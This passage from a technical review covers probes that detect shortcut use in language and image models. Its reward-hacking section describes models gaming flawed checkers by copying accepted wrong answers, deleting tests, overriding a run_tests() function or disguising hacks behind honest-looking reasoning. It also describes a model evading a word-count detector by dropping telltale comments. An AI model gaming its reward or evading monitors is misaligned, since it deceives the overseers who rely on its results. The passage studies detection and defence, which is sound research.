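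For most groups, a computer algebra system solves the physical law for the answer and checks that the detail doesn't appear in the formula. In the remaining groups, the detail is the unit the problem uses for a quantity, such as 200 W or 0.2 kW, and the system checks that the values are exactly equal. A change in the model's output therefore can't reflect a change in the correct answer.

The researchers measured the model's probability for the correct answer in each version. They labelled a group sensitive if this probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65 (0.5 in natural log) from the first version to any other. They chose this threshold before training any probes. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 70 of 140 groups and Llama-3.1-8B on 32. In the floor-area example, Qwen answered correctly all four times, but its probability for the correct answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 between the smallest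 and largest floor areas. The effects were largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer.

A linear probe on Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt then had to predict which groups were sensitive. The researchers tested it on groups it had not seen in training and compared it with other predictors:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct | 0.766 |
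| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the model's output probabilities | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.480 |

The sensitivity probe clearly did better than the language model, but its lead over entropy was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, and choosing the best of 28 layers favored the probe. Entropy is available without access to the activations, so it is unclear whether this probe is worth the trouble. A probe for correctness did just as well, which suggests that much of the signal reflects problem difficulty. After the researchers subtracted what the correctness probe could explain, the sensitivity probe still scored 0.738.

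Another probe, trained to predict which value of the irrelevant detail was in the prompt, scored 0.532, close to chance. Mishra and colleagues take this as confirmation that their labels reflect the model's behaviour and not the text. The detail still changed the model's confidence in half of the groups, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the model ignores the information. The probe may have scored low because the values have no common meaning across problems. The effect seems to depend on how close the number is to the answer, which a probe for the value alone wouldn't capture.

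The researchers intervened by disabling attention heads, the separate components that make up attention in each layer. They chose 20 strongly sensitive groups of problems in which the irrelevant number had the same unit as the answer. They measured recovery, the share of the original drop that the intervention removed, so 1.0 means the drop disappeared. The controls included copying in activations from other groups.

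| Intervention | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Disabling four heads at layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Disabling one of the four, head 11 | 1.848 |
| Activations from a group that has an irrelevant detail but isn't sensitive | 0.590 |
| Activations from a group with the same answer | 0.405 |
| The same kind of intervention at layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Random changes of equal size | 0.021 |
| Activations from an unrelated group | −0.037 |

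Accuracy on 40 other groups hardly changed (70.0% before and 71.3% after), so the intervention didn't cause general damage. These controls are good evidence that the heads, and head 11 in particular, help transmit the detail's influence. In Llama and a DeepSeek model, the same approach had no reliable effect.

A recovery of 1.87 is too high, because a recovery of 1.0 would already cancel the drop in confidence. At 1.87, a drop of 2 units of log-probability would become a rise of at least 1.74. The model's confidence still depends on the irrelevant detail, but in the opposite direction. The researchers also report an average of 0.969 with each group capped at 1.0, but the cap removes any excess recovery from the average. The sensitivity label also misses the excess, because it is based only on falls in confidence.

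The intervention also doesn't show that Qwen uses what the probe reads, because it disabled heads and left the probe's direction in place. The closest test added that direction to the activations on 30 groups that were not sensitive, and 37% of them became sensitive at twice the probe's normal scale. This steering result shows at most that the direction can contribute to sensitivity. Ablating the direction on the sensitive groups would test whether the model relies on it.

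### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran a similar test on a shortcut they had planted, so they knew which cue to look for and how strongly the model followed it. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the training reviews (about 70), they inserted one actor's name if the review was positive and another's if it was negative. When they put the "positive" actor's name into negative test reviews, or the "negative" actor's name into positive ones, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review altered this way.

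They used path patching to find where the model processed the names. Path patching is a form of activation patching that also controls which later components receive the copied activation. They replaced activations from a review containing a planted name with those from the same review with a neutral name. The first layer appeared to add information about the actor to the name's tokens. A few attention heads in the last layers then moved this information to the final token, where the model predicts the label.

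They also tested this explanation in reverse. Replacing a neutral name with the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. When they left the neutral name in the text and copied in only these components' activations from the run with the actor's name, accuracy fell by 11 points. The pathway accounts for more than half of the effect, and the rest must come through other pathways.

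Finally, they disabled the heads that had the largest effect on the label and measured accuracy again:

| Test reviews | Accuracy lost to the wrong actor, before | After disabling the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews with the "negative" actor | 20 points | 1 point |
| Negative reviews with the "positive" actor | 41 points | 11 points |
| Average | 30 points | 6 points |

Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the heads were not essential for judging the reviews. After the intervention, the "negative" actor had almost no effect, but the "positive" one still lowered accuracy by 11 points. The researchers note that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, so some of the remaining effect may come from heads that mattered less before.

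## Using probes to catch reward hacking

The tests so far used hints that somebody had chosen, but a language model can also find shortcuts that nobody planted. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. If the scoring program has a flaw, exploiting it earns the same reward as doing the task. This kind of shortcut is called reward hacking. Passing the flawed check corresponds to matching the hint label, and passing a sound check to matching the correct label.

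In this invented example, two models each write 1,000 programs. The flawed check runs a few tests that the models can see, and the sound check runs a larger set of hidden tests.

| Of 1,000 programs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both checks | 760 | 150 |
| Pass only the flawed check | 40 | 650 |
| Pass neither | 200 | 200 |
| **Training score** (flawed check) | 80% | 80% |
| **True accuracy** (sound check) | 76% | 15% |

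The formulas for the copying share don't apply here, because a correct program nearly always passes the flawed check too. The number of programs that pass only the flawed check is useful, but it can overstate or understate reward hacking. Model A's 40 may be honest programs with bugs that the visible tests missed. A control model trained with the sound check would show how many of those to expect. Model B's 150 may include programs that solve the problem and also tamper with the tests.

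Developers need a detector for reward hacking when they can't run a reliable check on every response. If they could, they would train on that check. The detector therefore has to work without the check's result.

### When the output already shows the hack

A 2026 experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic with a flawed checker. The checker accepted the correct answer but also the number obtained by changing every minus to a plus, so for 25 − 12 + 4 it accepted both 17 and 41. At first the model never gave the wrong answer that the checker accepted, so training could not reinforce it. The experimenter then printed that number in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer, added an example of copying it, and made the arithmetic problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

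A linear probe on the model's activations then had to separate copied answers from honest ones on new prompts:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Does the answer equal the number in the prompt? | 1.0 |
| Probe, averaged over the response | 0.998 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Model's probability for its own output | 0.91 |
| Probe, last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.54 |

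The test with shuffled labels shows that the probe had learned a real signal, but comparing two numbers worked better. The probe also gave no useful warning before the model started writing. All runs on the same prompt have the same activations at that point, so a probe there can learn which prompts make copying more likely but can't predict which runs will copy.

To produce a less obvious hack, the experimenter changed the checker to require several lines of working but not verify them. Fake working followed by the copied number would have earned the reward, but the model didn't learn this hack. It reasoned honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Training can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, and this one apparently never faked its working. The result comes from single runs on a toy task, and somewhat larger models do learn disguised hacks, as a later example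 shows.

### Labelling attempts as well as successes

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built detectors for a more realistic task. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a programming problem, with test results after each turn. In some runs the model could edit the visible tests, and in others it could only read them. The prompts permitted shortcuts because the model took them in only 0.9% of runs with read-only tests and a neutral prompt.

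For most runs, GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a program that prints the expected outputs without computing them. The researchers derived two labels from this:

- **Attempt:** the files contain a shortcut, whether or not it worked.
- **Success:** the files contain a shortcut, pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

If a model deletes one failing test but still fails another, the run is positive under the attempt label and negative under the success label. With editable tests, detectors trained on successes scored AUROCs of only 0.13 to 0.65 at finding attempts, while detectors trained on attempts scored 0.96 to 0.998. Several detectors trained on successes did worse than guessing because their training data labelled failed tampering as honest. The gap was much smaller with read-only tests. The attempt label is still the better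 target because training should discourage failed attempts too.

The researchers tested the detectors on new problems and calculated the AUROC within each problem before averaging. A detector therefore couldn't score well just by recognising problems that invite shortcuts. Their main activation probe gives every token a score from the activations at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. They compared it with these alternatives:

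| Detector | AUROC | Shortcuts caught with 1% false alarms | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes plus file features | 0.997 | 99% | 8.4 ms |
| Probe applied after asking "Did you respond truthfully?" | 0.993 | 91% | 30.8 ms |
| Main activation probe | 0.987 | 92% | 3.2 ms |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 75% | 1.2 ms |
| Word counts | 0.953 | 83% | 0.8 ms |
| Qwen3-8B asked whether the files take a shortcut | 0.785 | 68% | 35.7 ms |

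The main probe and the file features have almost the same AUROC, but the probe catches many more shortcuts at the same false alarm rate. This AUROC only compares scores within the same problem, whereas a detector in use needs one threshold for all problems. Combining the probe with the file features worked best.

These results can't show whether a probe detects hacks that aren't visible in the output. The labels describe only the final files, so a careful enough reader could assign the same labels from those files alone. When the tests were read-only, 93% of the cheating programs included a comment naming the shortcut.

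The probe's performance also depended on its training examples. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training set, the probe's AUROC on tampering fell from 0.97 to 0.76. On programs from a different environment, written by another model, it scored only 0.63. An attention probe scored 0.92 on those programs, although it had done slightly worse in the main comparison. A tester who moves a probe to a new environment therefore needs fresh labelled examples to check it.

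### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

A detector can also change what the model learns. A 2025 benchmark tested this on Qwen3-4B, using LeetCode programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. After training, it hacked the reward in 79% of responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also wrote its own test function.

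The researchers then repeated the training with different detectors. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged response or discarded flagged responses from the update. They trained three models for each combination:

| Detector | Accuracy during training | Penalising flagged responses | Discarding flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound check | 100% | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
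| Linear probe | 80% (with penalties) | 0% hacking | one of three models learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | about 50% | less hacking, but weaker coding | two of three models learned to hack, and weaker coding |

The probe's penalty even outperformed an otherwise accurate check with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random. That check was 90% accurate, but one of the three models trained with it learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect early signs of hacking. However, the check's accuracy and the probe's aren't comparable. The models trained with the probe's penalty produced at most three full hacks per run, out of about 51,000 responses, so nearly all the probe's errors must have been false alarms. These can slow learning, but they don't reinforce hacking the way missed hacks do.

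A response earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting, and lost 3 if the detector flagged it. A correctly formatted hack that passed therefore earned 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed. If the detector missed one hack in ten, the average was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 that an unflagged wrong answer earned. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from responses flagged by mistake.

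Discarding flagged responses gives the model no reason to avoid hacking. It also leaves fewer responses in each update, so any missed hacks have more influence on it. In one run with the probe, the detector discarded more than half of the responses, and missed hacks came to dominate the updates.

Jiang and colleagues also used their probes as penalties. They gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted the probe's score multiplied by a weight. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing programs cheated. With a weight of 2 or 10, that share fell to between 1% and 5%, and honest passing programs rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. A weight of 0.5 made no difference to cheating in a set-up that included problems whose visible tests required a wrong answer. Only a shortcut could pass those problems, as in a conflict test set. A typical cheating program scored 0.88 on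 the probe, so it earned 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while an honest program that failed earned slightly less than zero.

The penalty also worked without activations. In one set-up, a penalty based on file features left 2.5% of passing programs cheating, compared with 1.5% for the main probe, and produced slightly more honest passes. However, training against a detector can weaken it. The AUROC of a detector based on word counts fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model stopped writing the telltale comments.

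### Measuring how early the reward is secured

A model can also exploit a flaw while writing reasoning that looks honest. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method for detecting this without using activations. TRACE assumes that exploiting a flaw takes less work than solving the problem, so a hacking model can get the reward early in its reasoning.

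1. Cut the model's chain of thought at several points.
2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, and calculate the average reward from the flawed check. For maths problems, the researchers sampled five answers per point.
3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
4. Flag the response if its score exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

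Suppose the tester cuts off the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A hacking model might earn average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while an honest one might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.975 for the hacking model and 0.275 for the honest one.

The researchers planted two flaws in maths training. One disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number, and the other made the checker accept any negative number. With the second flaw, some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of their answer. A reader of the reasoning would see little wrong, but the early answers were already negative. To confirm that a response exploited the first flaw, the researchers replaced the ID with a wrong answer and checked that the model then failed. For the second, they rescored the response with a correct checker.

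TRACE had a higher F1 score than language models that read the reasoning, in tests on both maths and programming problems. The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. When a 3-billion-parameter model had learned to use leaked answers in maths, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and a 72-billion-parameter reader scored about 0.7. On programming problems with leaked solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader scored below 0.1.

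TRACE can also help find a flaw that nobody knows about. Wang and colleagues divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the leaked ID numbers.

However, a high score shows only that the model could answer early, perhaps because it found the problem easy or guessed from a few options. If the model already used hints before training, the threshold will be too high. The method also needs a chain of thought, and one small model trained on the programming task stopped writing one. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues compared TRACE with activation probes, so it is unclear which would catch more of these disguised hacks.

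### When a probe earns its place

A probe is worth considering when the output doesn't reveal the hack. The output fully revealed it in the arithmetic experiment, and most of the cheating programs revealed theirs too. The maths models that disguised their hacks would be a better test. Mirtaheri and Belkin's results are somewhat encouraging because their probes detected hint use better than a language model that read the reasoning did.

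A probe can also save time. The model computes its activations anyway, and the main HACKTRACE probe reads them in about an eighth of the time needed to generate one token, whereas TRACE needs several new answers for every response. But simple file features were faster still, and the time saved may hardly matter during reinforcement learning, where the probe took about 0.1 seconds per training step and the truthfulness question 0.7, while a whole step took about 107.

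The third reason is that a probe can give early warning, while features of the final files are unavailable until the model has written them. Jiang and colleagues found that the main probe's AUROC was 0.83 after a quarter of the last turn's text, 0.92 after half and 0.95 after three quarters. They didn't measure whether these warnings came before the shortcut.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found that signs of hacking often appear in the activations before the final output. But according to Jiang and colleagues, the study labeled each response by whether it came from a hacking model or a control, not by what the response did. A probe trained on such labels could learn other differences between the two models.

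Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a detector for GPT-OSS-20B before the model had learned to hack. They had another language model write examples of using an exploit, considering but rejecting it, and solving the problem honestly. They then ran GPT-OSS-20B on these texts and trained the detector on its activations. After reinforcement learning had taught GPT-OSS-20B to hack, the unchanged detector flagged every hacked response in a set of 553. It also flagged 14 responses that were not hacked, ten of which contained passages about hacking.

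In a related analysis, the activations began to shift towards patterns associated with hacking before the first token labelled as hacking. But the labels left out passages where the model only considered an exploit, so someone reading the reasoning might also have seen the hack coming. The detector was also trained on examples of the same three kinds of exploit that the later model could use. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can be ready before an expected hack appears, but it doesn't test hacks that nobody anticipated.

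## Suppressing a shortcut and testing whether it is gone

The penalties in the previous section changed what a model learned by lowering its reward. A probe can also change what a network learns directly, through the gradients that train it. Fuchs and colleagues call such a probe a neural stethoscope. They used it mainly on a network that predicts from a picture whether a tower of blocks will fall.

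The network's encoder turns the picture into activations, and its decoder turns the activations into an answer. The probe reads the activations and predicts something else, such as a visual cue. Let L_y be the network's error on the main task and L_s the probe's error on the cue. Training always adjusts the probe's own weights to lower L_s, but it adjusts the network's weights to lower

L = L_y + λL_s.

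The constant λ determines what the probe does to the network:

- If λ is zero, the probe only observes, like the probes in earlier sections.
- If λ is positive, the network learns to make the cue easier to read. This is auxiliary training.
- If λ is negative, the network learns to make the cue harder to read, while the probe keeps trying to read it. This is adversarial training.

Suppose λ is −0.5, the main error is 0.30 and the probe's error is 0.60, so L is zero. A change to the encoder might raise the probe's error to 0.69, which is what guessing between two options would give, and the main error to 0.32. L then falls to −0.025, so training favours this change, which hides the cue but makes the answers slightly worse.

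### The block towers

A tower stands if, at every joint, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the area of contact. Fuchs and colleagues call this global stability. Local stability applies the same rule to each block as if nothing stood on top of it. Small offsets can add up until a tower falls even though every block is locally stable, and a block that sticks out too far to be locally stable can stay put because the blocks above counterbalance it. Local stability is a natural hint because it is easy to see but does not determine whether the tower stands.

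The dataset has 4,000 towers of four kinds:

| | Tower stands | Tower falls |
|---|---|---|
| Every block looks stable | easy | hard |
| Some block looks unstable | hard | easy |

The cue is right on every easy tower and wrong on every hard one, so the hard towers form a conflict test set. Equal numbers of all four kinds form an independent test set. The researchers trained Inception-v4, the image network with the best results on this task at the time, on different parts of the data:

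| Training | Accuracy, easy towers | Accuracy, hard towers | Copying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard towers | 98% | 94% | 0.04 |
| Easy towers only | about 97% | 66% | 0.31 |
| Easy towers only, with an adversarial probe | still high | 88% | about 0.09 |

The copying share is again the gap between the two accuracies. The 97% follows from the researchers' statement that errors were 13 times as common on hard towers. The 0.09 is correct only if adversarial training left the 97% unchanged.

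To decide what to suppress, the researchers attached observing probes to many layers, giving each probe the same number of trainable connections so that larger layers had no advantage. Probes for global stability and for the joint where the tower fails improved through the last layer. Probes for local stability got worse after layer 7a, a late layer. The researchers concluded that local stability was a nuisance to suppress and that the location of the failing joint was useful information to promote, although these results can't show what the network uses.

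During adversarial training, the network was given correct answers for easy towers only, but it also received pictures of hard towers because the probe was trained on local-stability labels for both. Those extra pictures are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because auxiliary training used the same pictures and labels with a positive λ, and accuracy on hard towers fell. Local and global stability always agree on easy towers, so making local stability easier to read made it an even easier shortcut for the network to use.

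Fuchs and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the network's predictions and local stability, which serves as the measure of hint agreement. For yes-or-no predictions that split evenly on an independent test set, this correlation equals the copying share, so it would be about 0.31 for the network trained on easy towers.

The bias shrank as λ became more negative, until λ reached about −10. Beyond that point, accuracy on the main task fell and the correlation with the cue rose again. For numerical stability, the researchers had replaced the negative error with a positive error on flipped labels, which rewards the encoder for making the probe answer wrongly. A probe that is wrong more than half the time is still responding to the cue in reverse, so the encoder has to extract the cue, local stability, to push the probe's accuracy below 50%.

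In another experiment, they trained the network on hard towers only, and it scored 51% over all four kinds of tower. That average could come from guessing, or from a reversed shortcut that calls a tower stable when some block looks unstable, which would be right on every hard tower and wrong on every easy one. Adding an auxiliary probe that learned to locate the faulty joint raised accuracy to 90%. Values of λ between 0.5 and 16 helped substantially, smaller ones had too little effect, and at much larger ones the probe's objective outweighed the main task. The probe needs more detailed labels than the original task provides, so part of the gain comes from better supervision.

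### What a retrained probe found

During adversarial training, the probe's accuracy fell as if the network had discarded the cue. To test whether it had, Fuchs and colleagues froze the network after 120 passes through the data and trained only the probe. The probe's accuracy recovered to the level of a probe that only observed a network trained without adversarial training.

They attribute the earlier low scores to the encoder, which kept changing how it represented local stability, so the probe always lagged behind. The decoder also had to keep up with these changes, which may be why it came to rely less on the cue. The network's behaviour had improved, but the cue was as easy to read as before. A probe can therefore fail while the information is still present, or succeed when the network no longer takes the shortcut.

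Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a similar gap on tweets. Their network predicted sentiment while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the activations, using race labels estimated from language and location. After 50 passes, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets after the encoder had stopped changing, was right 56.0% of the time. On tweets not used in adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%. Without adversarial training it had been 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's score. When the adversary's weight, λ, was raised above 5, the network no longer learned the sentiment task.

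In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training to make a network estimate the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes of the samples. A separate logistic regression could still recover much of the hidden information, though usually less as the adversarial training became stronger.

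Even a newly trained probe can miss information about a feature that remains after suppression. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one feature. When they let the encoder adapt, the AUROC of a new linear probe for that feature fell from 0.87 to 0.51. A classifier built from decision trees still reached 0.72, down from 0.93. Adding a little random noise to the activations reduced that to 0.50, so the remaining signal was weak, but the linear probe alone would have suggested there was none.

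In a version with a fixed encoder, training suppressed the network's output for the feature, and its AUROC fell to about 0.5. Samanta and colleagues then restored only the constant added to that output, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. They needed the constant's old value, so this isn't a general way to undo suppression, but it shows that changing one number can bring back a suppressed behaviour when the information is still there.

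### Debiased models with a more readable bias

A cue can even become easier to read from a model's internal representations as the model relies on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT models with published methods for reducing reliance on known cues, then tested them. These methods train a weak model to learn the cue, then give more weight in the main model's training to items that the cue doesn't solve. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's error on each item by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an item's weight is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.81 when p is 0.1.

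They measured behaviour on a conflict test set, made up of the HANS items where shared words wrongly suggest that the first sentence implies the second. They then trained new linear probes to detect two cues in the activations. Overlap means that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, and subsequence means that the words also occur in the same order.

The probe results below are compression scores, which compare the number of bits needed to send the cue labels with and without a probe on the activations. A score of 1 means the activations don't help, and higher scores mean the cue is easier to read from them.

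| Model trained on MNLI | Overlap: compression | Overlap: conflict accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, another debiasing method | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The cues were easiest to read in the model they influenced least. BERT's compression was only 1.9 for both cues before any training on MNLI, so ordinary training had already made them easier to read, and debiasing made them easier still. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression further. One possible explanation is that a model has to detect a cue to counteract it.

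The pattern has exceptions. Mendelson and Belinkov measured the correlation between robustness and readability for seven combinations of cue and dataset. It was positive in six, from 0.29 to 0.76, but −0.26 for negation words in MNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, a similar dataset, two of the methods improved conflict accuracy without making the word-overlap cues more readable. Debiasing doesn't always make the cue more readable, but ranking these models by how little of the cue a probe could read would often have put the most robust one last.

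Medical images provide a more direct comparison because researchers deliberately varied readability. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They added a second output that predicted the patient's age and, as with the stethoscope, varied its influence from strongly positive to strongly negative. They then froze each network and trained a new linear predictor of age on its activations.

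Among networks from which this predictor could estimate age to within about nine years on average, how much performance varied with patient age depended on the training data. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when patients with and without the condition were of similar age, and by 47% when patients with the condition were about 11 years older. The predictor estimated age about equally well from both groups of networks, so its accuracy didn't distinguish them.

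Brown and colleagues instead test whether performance becomes more even across ages as age becomes harder to read from the network. This happened in the networks trained on the unequal data, which is evidence of a shortcut. In a network for skin conditions, acne detection also varied with age, and age was readable, but changing its readability had no clear effect, so the uneven performance probably had another cause. The test requires training many networks (five runs at each of 25 strengths), and it can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how strong it is.

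### How removing a cue can remove the task

Suppressing a shortcut can also harm the model's performance on its task. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe trained to detect a cue may also learn task features, even when the cue's own features are enough to predict it perfectly. Removing the features the probe uses will then remove task features too.

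1. Let the sign of *m* give the correct answer and the sign of *p* give the cue. The training items, written as (*m*, *p*), are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The cue agrees with the answer on the first two.
2. A probe for the cue could use *p* alone and be right every time. The items closest to its boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), would be at a distance of 1.
3. A probe that uses *m* + *p* is also right every time, but now every item is at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Logistic regression, trained for long enough on data like these, settles on the boundary with the widest margin, so it chooses *m* + *p*.
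4. Deleting this probe's direction changes (*m*, *p*) to ((*m* − *p*)/2, (*p* − *m*)/2). The items (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both become (0, 0), so nothing in the activations distinguishes their answers any more.
5. A task classifier that used only *m* now receives (*m* − *p*)/2. For (1, 3) it receives −1 and for (1, −3) it receives 2, so it gives opposite answers to two items with the same *m*. It ignored the cue before the deletion and depends on it afterwards.
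6. The other two training items are now (−2, 2) and (2, −2), from which a new probe can still read the cue. Deleting that direction as well leaves only zeros.

The damage occurs because the answer and the cue agree on the items closest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for fixed activations, then test it on real models without holding the activations fixed. They started with classifiers trained on data in which the cue never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned it and removing it should have changed nothing. On MNLI, with negation words as the cue, repeated deletion reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the cue and the answer were correlated in the probe's training data. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

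Stopping the deletion early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the cue than it was before. On an artificial task where the cue and the answer agreed 80% of the time, changing the cue in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the point when its accuracy first dropped. This shift was larger than before the deletion.

This complicates the ablation tests described earlier, because accuracy may fall after a tester deletes a property only because the model was using task features that the probe picked up by mistake. Deleting random directions doesn't control for this, because random directions don't single out features correlated with the property. The BERT results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the model uses parts of speech. In a hint test, the tester can reduce the problem by fitting the probe on prompts with independent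 hints, but too many deletions can still destroy the task features. On the artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even when the cue and the answer were uncorrelated.

Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues show that an encoder can keep some of the cue while the adversary's accuracy is as low as it would be if the cue were gone. If the cue also helps separate the correct answers by a wider margin, training favors the encoder that keeps it. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced but didn't eliminate reliance on negation words in MNLI, and it made no significant difference on the tweet tasks. It even made a classifier that had ignored the cue start using it.

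The stethoscope probably did better on the block towers because its probe also had labels for hard towers. On easy towers alone, the labels for local and global stability are identical, so hiding one means hiding the other. Fuchs and colleagues avoided this problem in their second digit experiment by using 100 kinds of hint for ten digits, so that the network could in theory hide the hint without hiding the digit.

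Suppressing a shortcut can fail even when the right cue has been found. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that correctly identified colour as the shortcut in networks trained on coloured digits. But suppressing the colour-related parts of the activations didn't consistently help, and in some settings it lowered accuracy on the group of items where the network did worst.

Kumar and colleagues recommend judging the result by comparing the model's accuracy on items where the cue is misleading (A) with that of a classifier that doesn't use the cue (A*). Their spuriousness score is |1 − A/A*|. For the block towers, the network trained on all four kinds can serve as a rough reference, with A* = 0.94. The score falls from 0.30 before adversarial training (A = 0.66) to 0.06 after it (A = 0.88).

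### Predicting when mitigation will help

Since suppression is costly and can do harm, it would be useful to know in advance when it will pay off. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper at an ACL student workshop, proposes an answer based on the directions of two linear probes. One probe predicts the task's answer and the other predicts the cue. If their weights are **w**_c and **w**_s, the entanglement score is

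|**w**_c · **w**_s| / (|**w**_c| |**w**_s|),

the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. In the invented example above, the ideal probes for the answer and the cue would score 0, while the probe on *m* + *p* would score 0.71 against the ideal one for the answer. The idea is that a cue does harm when its direction lines up with the task's, and that a cue with a separate direction can be readable but harmless.

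Singh trained two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data where one of three cues matched the answer 99% of the time. Two of the cues were artificially added to film reviews. One put negative reviews in capital letters and positive ones in lower case, and the other added a prefix naming "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2". The third cue was word overlap in MNLI. Singh then added a training penalty that discourages alignment between the two directions. The comparison method, Just Train Twice, trains a model once, then again with more weight on the items it got wrong.

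| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | Alignment penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

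These are accuracies on reviews without the cue, or on MNLI items where overlap doesn't predict the answer. The penalty helped with capital letters and word overlap but not with the speaker prefix. Probes could detect the prefix almost perfectly, but its entanglement score after ordinary training was below 0.01, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for capital letters. Singh concludes that the score can be used to tell when mitigation is worthwhile.

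The figures need replication before anyone relies on that conclusion. The penalty gained exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it helped and lost exactly 0.2 points in the other two. Separate experiments on two models and different tasks would very rarely agree to the decimal place. The scores recorded during training don't support a clear division either, since word overlap and the speaker prefix have similar ranges, from roughly 0.06 to 0.15.

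A low score also didn't mean the cue was harmless. Llama was 14 points less accurate without the speaker prefix than with it, almost the same as the 15-point gap for word overlap. Just Train Twice, a different kind of mitigation, narrowed the prefix gap slightly where this kind did not. It did little for capital letters, probably because Llama got only 7 of 10,000 training items wrong after the first round of training, which left too few errors to learn from.

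At most, the score might predict whether this particular penalty will work. A lower score afterward doesn't prove that the penalty worked, because the penalty is designed to lower the score.

### A protocol for judging suppression

The test of whether the shortcut is gone is how the model answers when the cue points to a wrong answer. A new probe can supplement this test but not replace it.

1. Before training, set aside conflict items in two groups, one for choosing λ and one for the final test. If the task has only two answers, include items where the cue is right as well, since conflict items alone are then ambiguous.
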